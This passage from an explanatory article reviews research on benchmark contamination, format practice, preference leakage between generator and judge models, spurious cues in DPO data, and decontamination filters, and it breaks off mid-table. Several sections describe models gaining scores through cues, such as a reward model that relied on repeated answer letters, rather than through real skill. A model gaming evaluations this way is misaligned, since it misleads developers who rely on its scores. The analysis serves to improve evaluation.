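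Corrections of this kind change how models rank. On MMLU, the 56 models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 family was ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at the level of guessing. Afterwards, scores in all three families followed nearly the same trend as compute increased. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

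The correction works less well when the practice data doesn't match the test. Hugging Face revised its public leaderboard in June 2024, partly to avoid contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested five of the new benchmarks using the same practice data as before. The table shows how many points newer models lead older ones by at equal compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before practice | After practice |
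|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant after practice. The number of options explains part of the MMLU-Pro gap. Most practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice with letters beyond D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. They suggest that MATH is similar, because its problems contain far more typeset equations than the practice data. But a gap would also remain if newer models were better at hard mathematics, and we can't tell from these results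 which explanation is right.

GPQA gives more reason to doubt that new or secret questions solve the problem. Its creators restrict access to the test set, and the leaderboard's maintainers considered it free of contamination. Newer models still had an advantage on it, and general practice with multiple-choice questions removed nearly all of that advantage.

### What happens to model rankings

If unequal practice distorts benchmark scores, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training set, which produced 1,464 models. These training sets match the tests more closely than the MMLU practice set did, because their questions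 usually come from the same collection as the test questions.

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 in direct testing to 0.76 after practice. Ignoring ties, this means the share of model pairs on which two benchmarks agreed rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The most striking change was for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark whose average $\tau$ with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of practice, gave an average $\tau$ of 0.61.

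Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also used principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying scales that explain most of the variation in a table of scores. One scale explained 70% of the variation in direct testing and 86% after practice, and models' scores on it rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest the other scales in direct testing may reflect what each model happened to practise.

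Much of the agreement, however, comes from comparing large models with small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average $\tau$ was only 0.19 in direct testing and 0.28 after practice. It rose from 0.15 to 0.43 for models with 9 to 10 billion parameters, and barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.56, for those with 1 to 2 billion. A developer testing whether a new alignment dataset improved a model compares two versions of the same size. This is much harder than telling a 14-billion-parameter model from a 70-million-parameter one, and the method is much less reliable for such same-size comparisons.

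The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, which may make the method look better. They also left out one whose ranking of models in direct testing conflicted with nearly all the others, probably because of an odd prompt template. Leaving that one out raises the agreement in direct testing, which makes the method look worse by comparison.

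Proponents of train-before-test say that it measures a model's "potential", meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, while direct testing measures what a user gets today. Potential depends on how much adaptation the model receives. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how to measure this effect by fine-tuning different base models on increasing amounts of the same data and recording how many points each gains per tenfold increase. Suppose that after 1,000 examples one model scores 50 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while another scores 42 and gains 8. They draw level at 100,000 examples, and the second is ahead at a million. The paper finds cases where a model that starts lower overtakes one that starts higher. A comparison after equal practice can therefore depend on when the practice stops, unless both models have levelled off.

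The method also takes a lot of computation. For the original 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors and testing took about 400. Many newer benchmarks come without training data. Some companies also don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so independent researchers may be unable to apply the method to the models people use most.

### Practice without a training set

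Wang and Heckel's method, published in March 2026, needs almost no labelled data. They were responding to the shortage of training sets and to how much results depend on which one is used. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. This variation makes it hard to trust a correction that depends on the tester's choice of dataset.

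Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model generates 32 responses to a single question with a known answer, and training makes the correct responses more likely. Repeating this on the same question teaches the model what sort of answer the task requires, such as a final number in a box. The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model generates 32 responses to each question, a program treats the most common final answer as correct, and training rewards the responses that gave it.

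Wang and Heckel applied this to GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks that ranked models differently. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The choice of the one labelled example changed MATH500 accuracy by less than a point. For a small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, while fine-tuning on the data that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used took 32 times as long.

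To check for overfitting to the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models did almost as well on the half they had not seen, so they were not just settling on answers to particular questions. But the two halves share a source and a style, and the check can't show how far the improvement extends beyond MATH500.

Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had specially trained to reason led the base model by 27 points on average, according to the scores in their original papers. After Wang and Heckel's procedure gave the models equal practice, that gap nearly disappeared. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept its lead, so learning from a stronger model can produce gains that the base model can't reach through practice alone.

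Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported reasoning gains may reflect familiarity with the task. The size of the effect is uncertain because the scores before practice come mostly from other teams' papers, while the scores after it come from Wang and Heckel's own runs, with responses limited to about 3,000 tokens. In one comparison, a specially trained Llama model fell from 50.0% to 46.3% on MATH500 after practice. Either the two sets of scores were measured under different conditions or the extra training did some harm.

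Training on majority votes may also improve more than familiarity with the format. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the others. The correct answer wins the vote, training rewards it, and the model may end up right nearly every time. It has learned no new mathematics, but it is now more reliable, which a user who asks only once would notice. If special training for reasoning had mainly made models more reliable, the base model would catch up as Wang and Heckel observed. Their experiment can't show whether the lost lead came from familiarity with the format or from consistency.

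Another test used a medical benchmark that has no training set. The model reads a real patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, then chooses among four diagnoses. With practice, Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. For this benchmark, the first stage used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis. Without that stage, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a majority vote rewards any answer that the model repeats often enough.

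As that failure illustrates, a majority vote is a useful reward only if the model already gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. A program must also be able to tell when two answers match, so Wang and Heckel say the method doesn't suit code generation, where two correct programs can look quite different. Open-ended alignment tasks, such as giving honest advice, have the same problem.

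### When practice reveals a skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept training on the test task partly because they think nobody can prevent it. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt contrasts a worse student who prepared well for an exam with a better student who prepared less. Anyone who wants the better student needs to adjust the results for preparation.

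This position includes a strong argument that a ban on format practice would be hard to enforce. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that most of the 30 models they reviewed had no public figures on how much of the test data was in the training data. Outsiders can't calculate these figures without access to the training data, and even complete figures wouldn't measure format practice. But the difficulty of enforcing a ban doesn't show that format practice is harmless, because it could still make scores misleading.

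*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) is harsher and classifies deliberately training on benchmark datasets as manipulation. In its mathematical model, a leaderboard combines results on many datasets into one ranking, and a developer chooses which datasets to train on and how much effort to put into each. For leaderboards that combine rankings, under the assumption that doing better on one dataset never lowers a model's overall rank, the developer's best strategy is to improve as much as possible on every dataset it has chosen.

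The two sides disagree less than their wording implies. In the manipulation, one developer gives its model special preparation while the testing procedure stays the same for everyone. Train-before-test gives every model that preparation. Both sides accept that unequal practice distorts a ranking, and they differ mainly over whether to blame the developer or change the test.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes laboratories building training environments for tasks close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and writes that "Training on the test set is a new art form." On this view, models improve on tasks similar to the benchmarks and stay weak on others. Giving every model equal practice on those similar tasks would make comparisons fairer, but the scores would still not show users how well the models do on tasks that no benchmark covers.

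Format practice probably reveals a skill rather than teaching it when the model already shows the ability in another format, or when the practice is too small to have taught it. Older models did about as well as newer ones on MMLU in cloze form, so practice mostly let them express what they knew as answer letters. The Llama base model in Wang and Heckel's comparison went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 after training on one labelled problem and its own votes. That can't have taught it so much mathematics, so the original score badly understated its ability.

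Practice raises the score without improving the skill being tested when it teaches a model to find the correct option without solving the problem. The timetable questions in the previous section are an example, and changing their wrong options would remove the gain. Learning to put the answer letter where the marking program reads it is different, because it doesn't help the model tell which option is correct.

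Sometimes answering in a set format is part of the job. If a hospital needs software that reads a complete file and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list, the model must be able to answer in that form, and practicing it makes the model better at the actual work. The same gain may help little in a clinic where the model has to decide what to ask next. Wang and Heckel tested only the version of the medical benchmark that supplies all the information at once, so the comparison with doctors applies to that kind of work, not to the conversational version.

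Train-before-test can also hide real learning. Suppose a new dataset teaches a model to solve equations, and the practice data teaches the same thing. The original model catches up during practice, the gap closes, and the new dataset appears to have taught only format. A closed gap is good evidence of format practice only if the practice data could teach the format but not the skill. The reading-comprehension questions used as practice for MMLU nearly meet this condition, but 600,000 mathematics problems do not. The choice of practice data therefore matters as much as the choice of benchmark when a developer tests a new alignment dataset. A table of scores for each training set on each test can show where the practice data was poorly chosen.

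Another check requires no training. *No Second Run* uses several evaluation protocols and takes the model's best score, because any single protocol may underestimate what a model has learned. If a new dataset improves the score in one format but not the best score across formats, it has probably taught the model to express what it already knew in that format.

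## Shared answer styles, generators and judges in preference data

Practice with lettered questions helps because a program reads the answer from a fixed place in the response. On open-ended benchmarks, a judge compares whole responses, so length, tone and layout can all affect the score. A model can learn all three from preference data for almost any task.

### How DPO learns a cue

If a developer takes every chosen response from a large model and every rejected one from a small model, the large model's style may predict the winner better than accuracy does.

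The DPO loss shows why a model would learn such a cue. For a single pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model in training assigns to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen starting copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The margin $m$ measures how much training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one.

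At the start the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the model can widen the margin by raising the probability of any token that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Learning to open with a bold heading helps with every pair whose chosen response has one, while learning the date of a treaty helps with only one pair, so the model is likely to learn the heading first.

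The cue then interferes with learning anything else from the pair. The pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.007 when $m = 5$. If the heading alone brings the margin to 5, the factor falls to little more than 1% of its initial value, even if the model has not learned why the chosen answer was right.

Suppose one dataset trains a model to summarise legal letters and another trains it to explain school chemistry. In both, the chosen responses come from the same large model, which opens with a bold heading and closes with a one-line summary, and the rejected responses are plain paragraphs from a small model. A model trained only on the legal dataset will tend to put headings in its chemistry explanations too, and a judge that favours headings will score those explanations higher, as with the travel-planning data in the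 first section.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *UltraFeedback* by drawing responses from 17 models, including several sizes from the same family, so that a single family's style would appear in both good and bad responses. This weakens the link between style and quality. But GPT-4 scored all 255,864 responses, so the whole dataset still reflects GPT-4's preferences.

### When the source decides the winner

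Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what happens when the source of a response determines its label. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated how harmful each response was from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

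The table gives the average success rate over the six models, with the lowest and highest in the last column.

| Responses in each pair | What decides the winner | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from an existing dataset, and the model's own | The source | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger open model's, and the model's own | The source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's, and the model's own | The source | 54% | 30–66% |
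| Pool of six models of similar size | A reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Both from an existing dataset | Human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Pool of all 11 models | A reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Both the model's own | A reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but the table more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that most of the improvement comes from letting a reward model or a person choose the preferred response. This cuts the success rate from over 50% to under 30%. Both responses in the human-labelled pairs come from other models, yet these pairs give far better results than pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own. So text from other models does limited harm as long as its origin doesn't reveal the label.

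The same experiments also measured attack success by checking for stock refusal phrases instead of using a judge, and those results again weaken the case for self-generated data. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time on average against models trained on their own responses, compared with 36% against models trained on the pool of 11. The three methods that chose the preferred response by its source were still the worst, at 77% to 86%.

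The training curves are consistent with the model relying on a cue. When GPT-4o's responses were the winners, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When both responses came from the model itself, the loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses, and it separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs that are very easy to classify probably let the model succeed with a cue, while pairs that are very hard to classify may contain little information about safety.

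What the cue was is still unclear. Wang and colleagues took the pairs with a human-preferred winner, on which one model had an attack success rate of 51%, and removed three suspects in turn:

- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- Stripping stray formatting, such as speaker labels and bullet symbols, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%.

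With 100 test requests, each of these rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the changes is clearly real. The model may have used some subtler feature of style, or many of the labels may have been wrong. When pairs are labeled by source alone, nobody checks whether the model's own response was safer, and a pair that rejects a good refusal teaches the model not to refuse.

None of this showed up on ordinary benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, each model's average over five tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, varied by at most about 2 points between methods. Those models were trained on pairs from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can score normally on MMLU and still be unsafe. But it suggests that a developer who evaluates a pairing method only on general benchmarks could miss a serious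 problem with using it for safety.

### Which cues do damage

The More is Less experiments varied several things at once. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted known cues instead. They made training sets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had one of nine misleading patterns, then trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each set using SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), for a total of 162 trained models. KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

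The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three model sizes, as the share of misleading examples goes from 10% to 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: every correct answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
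| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: the answer is always in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document: every chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: correct responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

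The other two patterns involved instructions that most of the models almost never followed, so they say little about cues.

Shuieh and colleagues report that preference methods do better in mathematics and SFT does better on questions about a document. Accuracy follows this pattern in nearly every row of their results, but on document questions DPO was less affected by misleading cues. When every chosen response was "no answer", SFT lost 36 points and DPO lost less than 3. When the answers were always late in the text, SFT lost 12 points and DPO hardly changed.

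Part of this resistance may come from the training settings. SFT used nearly seven times DPO's learning rate and trained for three epochs instead of one. A model that training has barely changed will keep its old strengths and weaknesses whatever the data contains, and the DPO column roughly fits that pattern. DPO seems to have learned a cue in *More is Less*, but there the source revealed the label in every pair, and the models were base models that had received only a short round of SFT.

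The word and date cues had almost no effect on accuracy with any method, which makes sense because an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be correct. The most damaging cues changed the model's answer or which part of the input it used. Accuracy can't show whether a model has learned a harmless habit, such as adding dates. The habit makes no difference on a benchmark scored by a program, but it would raise the score from a judge that favors answers with dates.

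### When the judge is related to the generator

A judge is especially likely to reward such habits if it has them too. In Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage (ICLR 2026), GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B served as both generators and judges. Each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues then used SFT to train a separate copy of a student model on each set of responses, starting from a base model so that no earlier instruction data would interfere. The judges compared the students' responses on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

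Their measure compares how two judges treat two students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student $i$, and $A_j$ is the same for student $j$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. With Gemini as the judge, the GPT-4o student won only 36.8%. Its average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o put it 19.9% above the average. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini judging and 44.9% with GPT-4o judging, which puts it 16.9% above its average. The mean of the two figures is 18.4%.

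When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the change in win rate from swapping judges. Here, swapping judges changed the win rate by 18.3 points and reversed the result, since each judge ranked its own student first.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
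| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The last row is the exception and is hard to interpret. Its near-zero score could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that GPT-4o and LLaMA favour similar styles and so each favours both students equally. Every large score in the table involves Gemini. When three people compared responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions, their judgements also suggested that Gemini was the most biased towards its students and LLaMA the least.

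Measuring self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, raises a related difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a gap in scores can reflect better responses as well as bias, and they use separate "gold" judgments to estimate quality. The leakage score partly avoids this problem because both judges evaluate the same two students, and a better student should do well with both. However, the score can't show which judge is wrong.

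Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of GPT-4o's and Gemini's Mistral students with looser relationships between generator and judge:

- **Same model:** 23.6% on average over the two benchmarks.
- **Inheritance:** 19.3% when the generator was itself a model trained on the judge's output, and 22.3% when the second round of training used different prompts.
- **Same family:** 8.9% for close relatives, such as data from GPT-4o with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, and 2.8% for older relatives such as GPT-3.5-turbo.

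The inheritance result with different prompts is the most relevant to contamination between tasks. The judge's preferences persisted through two rounds of training and a change of prompts with no visible loss, so they can't depend on particular questions. But both sets of prompts came from UltraFeedback, so this is a weaker test than a change of task.

The bias was smallest in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and larger in programming and writing. The judges' stated reasons followed the same pattern, with less bias in comments on completeness than in comments on fairness. This is unfortunate for alignment, because developers most need judges to assess helpfulness, tone and responsible advice.

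Style seems to explain a good part of the effect. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. A model told to change the wording will probably change the style as well, so these figures don't isolate each feature's contribution.

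The judges did little better than guessing when asked to recognise their students' responses, but a small classifier sorted responses among the three students with 82.4% accuracy, so the responses do contain traces that the judges missed. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't reduce the bias, which was 18.3 with the warning and 17.8 without it on comparisons that people had already labelled.

DPO gave a much lower leakage score than SFT, 5.2% against 23.6%, but the two experiments used the generator differently. In the DPO experiment, the generator only chose between two responses, whereas in the SFT experiment the student learned to reproduce the generator's own text. Many preference datasets use the stronger model's text as the chosen response, as in the worst rows of the safety experiment, so the 5.2% is little evidence that DPO is safe with those datasets.

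### One generator behind several datasets

A student learns a style from its training data as a whole and carries it into most of what it writes. This is why using one generator for several datasets can raise scores on all the benchmarks that a related judge marks. As a rough model, the score on benchmark $b$ with judge $J$ is

$$S_{b,J} = Q_b + \lambda_{b,J}\, s,$$

where $Q_b$ is the quality of the student's responses, $s$ is how much of the generator's style it has learned, and $\lambda_{b,J}$ is how much the judge rewards that style on this benchmark. The style term $s$ has no label for the task. Every dataset from the same generator adds to it, and the increase counts on every benchmark where $\lambda_{b,J}$ is positive. On mathematics it would be close to zero, and on writing it would be larger.

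Suppose a developer has one generator write 10,000 examples each for travel planning, code explanation and emotional support, and trains a model on all three sets. A judge related to the generator then gives the model higher marks on benchmarks of all three skills. The developer suspects the travel data and replaces it with human-written examples. The travel score may barely fall, because two thirds of the generator's text remains. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no threshold below which it disappeared, so replacing one dataset should reduce leakage on all three benchmarks but not eliminate it.

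Agreement between benchmarks can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, another test of open-ended conversation, all used GPT-4 as the judge. If a developer's GPT-4-generated data raises all three scores, the results are not fully independent, because the same judge scored the answers to all three sets of questions. The developer can check the gains by having an unrelated judge score the answers.

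It is much less certain how much this has distorted public rankings. Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote for the response they prefer. GPT-4 Preview, judging itself, ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval. The three sizes of Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher. With about 40 models in the comparison and only three Vicunas, a difference this small could easily be chance.

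A style that an LLM judge prefers may also be a real improvement, though the judge's score can still exaggerate it. According to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them, improvements from building a judge into such a system hold up when people do the grading, but the same model should not be used to rank the resulting systems.

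### Test prompts inside preference datasets

Preference datasets can also contain the test questions themselves. Two well-documented overlaps show that the effect on scores is hard to predict, so a suspicious gain may not come from the overlap.

The Tülu 3 team found TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback because Cui and colleagues, who wanted prompts about truthfulness, had deliberately included all of them. Other developers later contaminated their evaluations by accident when they treated UltraFeedback as general preference data and then reported TruthfulQA scores. Lambert raised this on Hugging Face's leaderboard forum in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He named Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model trained on the dataset, and expected its score to be unrealistically high. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion because nobody had continued it.

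Lambert's post doesn't estimate the boost. The preference data described in *Tulu 3* (2024), the project's technical report, included only a decontaminated part of UltraFeedback, but TruthfulQA scores still rose during preference tuning, from 46.8 to 56.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.7 to 67.9 for the 70-billion one. Scores can therefore rise by about 10 points even after developers remove the matching prompts. The gain may come partly from greater honesty and partly from the cautious style that TruthfulQA rewards.

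The general-task results in *More is Less* show a similar pattern. With UltraFeedback prompts, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA when the preferred responses came from GPT-4o than when the models wrote both responses themselves, but their average scores on the other four benchmarks were slightly lower. The TruthfulQA gain could come from GPT-4o's answers to the benchmark's own questions, if that copy of UltraFeedback still contained them, or from GPT-4o's caution with questions that sound like traps.

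The second overlap concerns RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, and one reached first place on the benchmark. The RewardBench team then told the researchers that thousands of their prompts matched the test. The matching script found that 5,402 training prompts shared runs of at least seven words with 673 prompts in RewardBench.

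Most of the matching prompts came from a synthetic dataset made by the Magpie method, in which the generator invents the user's prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert writes that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated. He thinks Meta probably trained the generator, Llama 3.1 405B, on some of the prompts. RewardBench took some of its prompts from sources that drew on popular training sets such as Alpaca, so the benchmark and the generator may have gotten the text from the same source. In Lambert's breakdown, 530 of the 673 matches were mathematics or coding problems.

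Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the Magpie subset and trained the models again. The average scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every remaining match gave nearly the same results. A likely reason is that RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two particular responses, and seeing the prompt with two other responses doesn't show which one that is. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs also conflicted with RewardBench's.

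The script that found matches in Skywork's data also found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K, another collection that developers often use to train reward models, and 2,394 in a dataset called Nectar. Lambert also lists overlaps between Evol-CodeAlpaca and the coding benchmark HumanEval, and between WildChat and safety evaluations. The problem persists in current training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says that four datasets, one of them public instruction-style data, supplied about two thirds of the documents the models' developers removed.

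A reward model can also learn the format of a test. Zhilin Wang (2025) found this with a later Skywork model in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. One part of the JudgeBench benchmark uses questions from MMLU-Pro, and the answering model must repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, then retested five Skywork reward models. Four of them lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, but the newest model, trained on the most data, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%.

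Before the deletion, that model scored nearly 6 points higher than a sibling trained on less data, but afterwards it scored 3 points lower. Wang calls contamination possible but not certain, since Skywork had not released the data. There are also only 154 questions, so each one counts for 0.65 points. Whatever the cause, the extra accuracy depended on a string of letters that no user would ask for. A developer who trusted the original score could choose this reward model to train a chatbot, and its ratings would then shape the chatbot's responses on every task.

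## How far benchmark-like data inflates scores, and why filters miss it

The script that found test prompts in preference data worked by matching wording, but synthetic data can closely resemble a benchmark while sharing little of its wording. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much such data raises scores and how little of it the usual filters remove.

### How the filters work

An n-gram filter lowercases each test item, strips its punctuation, and stores every run of $n$ consecutive words. It then deletes any training item that contains one of those runs. Some developers, including the Tülu 3 team, delete a training item only if the matching runs cover a large enough share of the test item.

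Suppose the train question from the first section reads, "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long does the journey take?" It has 15 words, so a filter with $n = 13$ stores three runs. A generator then writes, "A ferry departs at 14:10 and docks at 16:45. How long is the crossing?" The longest run the two questions share is four words, so the ferry question stays in the training data even though its answer is the same. Setting $n = 4$ would catch it but would also delete every training item that contains "how long does the", so developers use longer runs. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found stated run lengths between 10 and 20. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check on meaning, without explaining the method.

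Embedding filters compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the filter calculates the cosine similarity between a training item's vector $u$ and a test item's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

An embedding filter deletes training items whose similarity to a test item exceeds some threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because texts about the same subject have similar vectors whether or not they pose the same problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked pairs of training and test items by hand and with a language model, 60–85% of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none below 0.35 were. Between those values, the share of duplicates rose gradually, so any cut-off either leaves in many duplicates or removes many ordinary examples.

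### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose developers have published its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of its instruction, preference and reinforcement learning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each dataset and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then reviewed the pairs that Flash flagged.

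The results varied greatly between benchmarks:

- **MBPP:** every problem had at least one semantic duplicate.
- **CodeForces,** a set of competitive programming problems: 76% had at least one.
- **MuSR,** from which they used 250 murder mysteries: none turned up.
- **ZebraLogic,** a set of logic-grid puzzles: the reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

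Spiesberger and colleagues call these prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported. That is less certain for a statistic that counts a test item as duplicated if even one of its 100 matches is judged a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, 63% of test items would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The MBPP result is safe, since the judge marked 40% of the sampled matches as duplicates, far too many to be explained by mistakes. The CodeForces result depends on 1,150 confirmed pairs for 468 problems, or about 2.5 each, so a few errors would matter more.

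It also depends on a broad definition of a match. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements but the same algorithm solves both. In one MBPP item, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching training example, it is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. These are the same problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is a good part of solving the test item. Other pairs are clearer matches. For example, an instruction to return the even numbers in a list appears in both the training data and the benchmark, in different words.

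Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates. The table shows the share that each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
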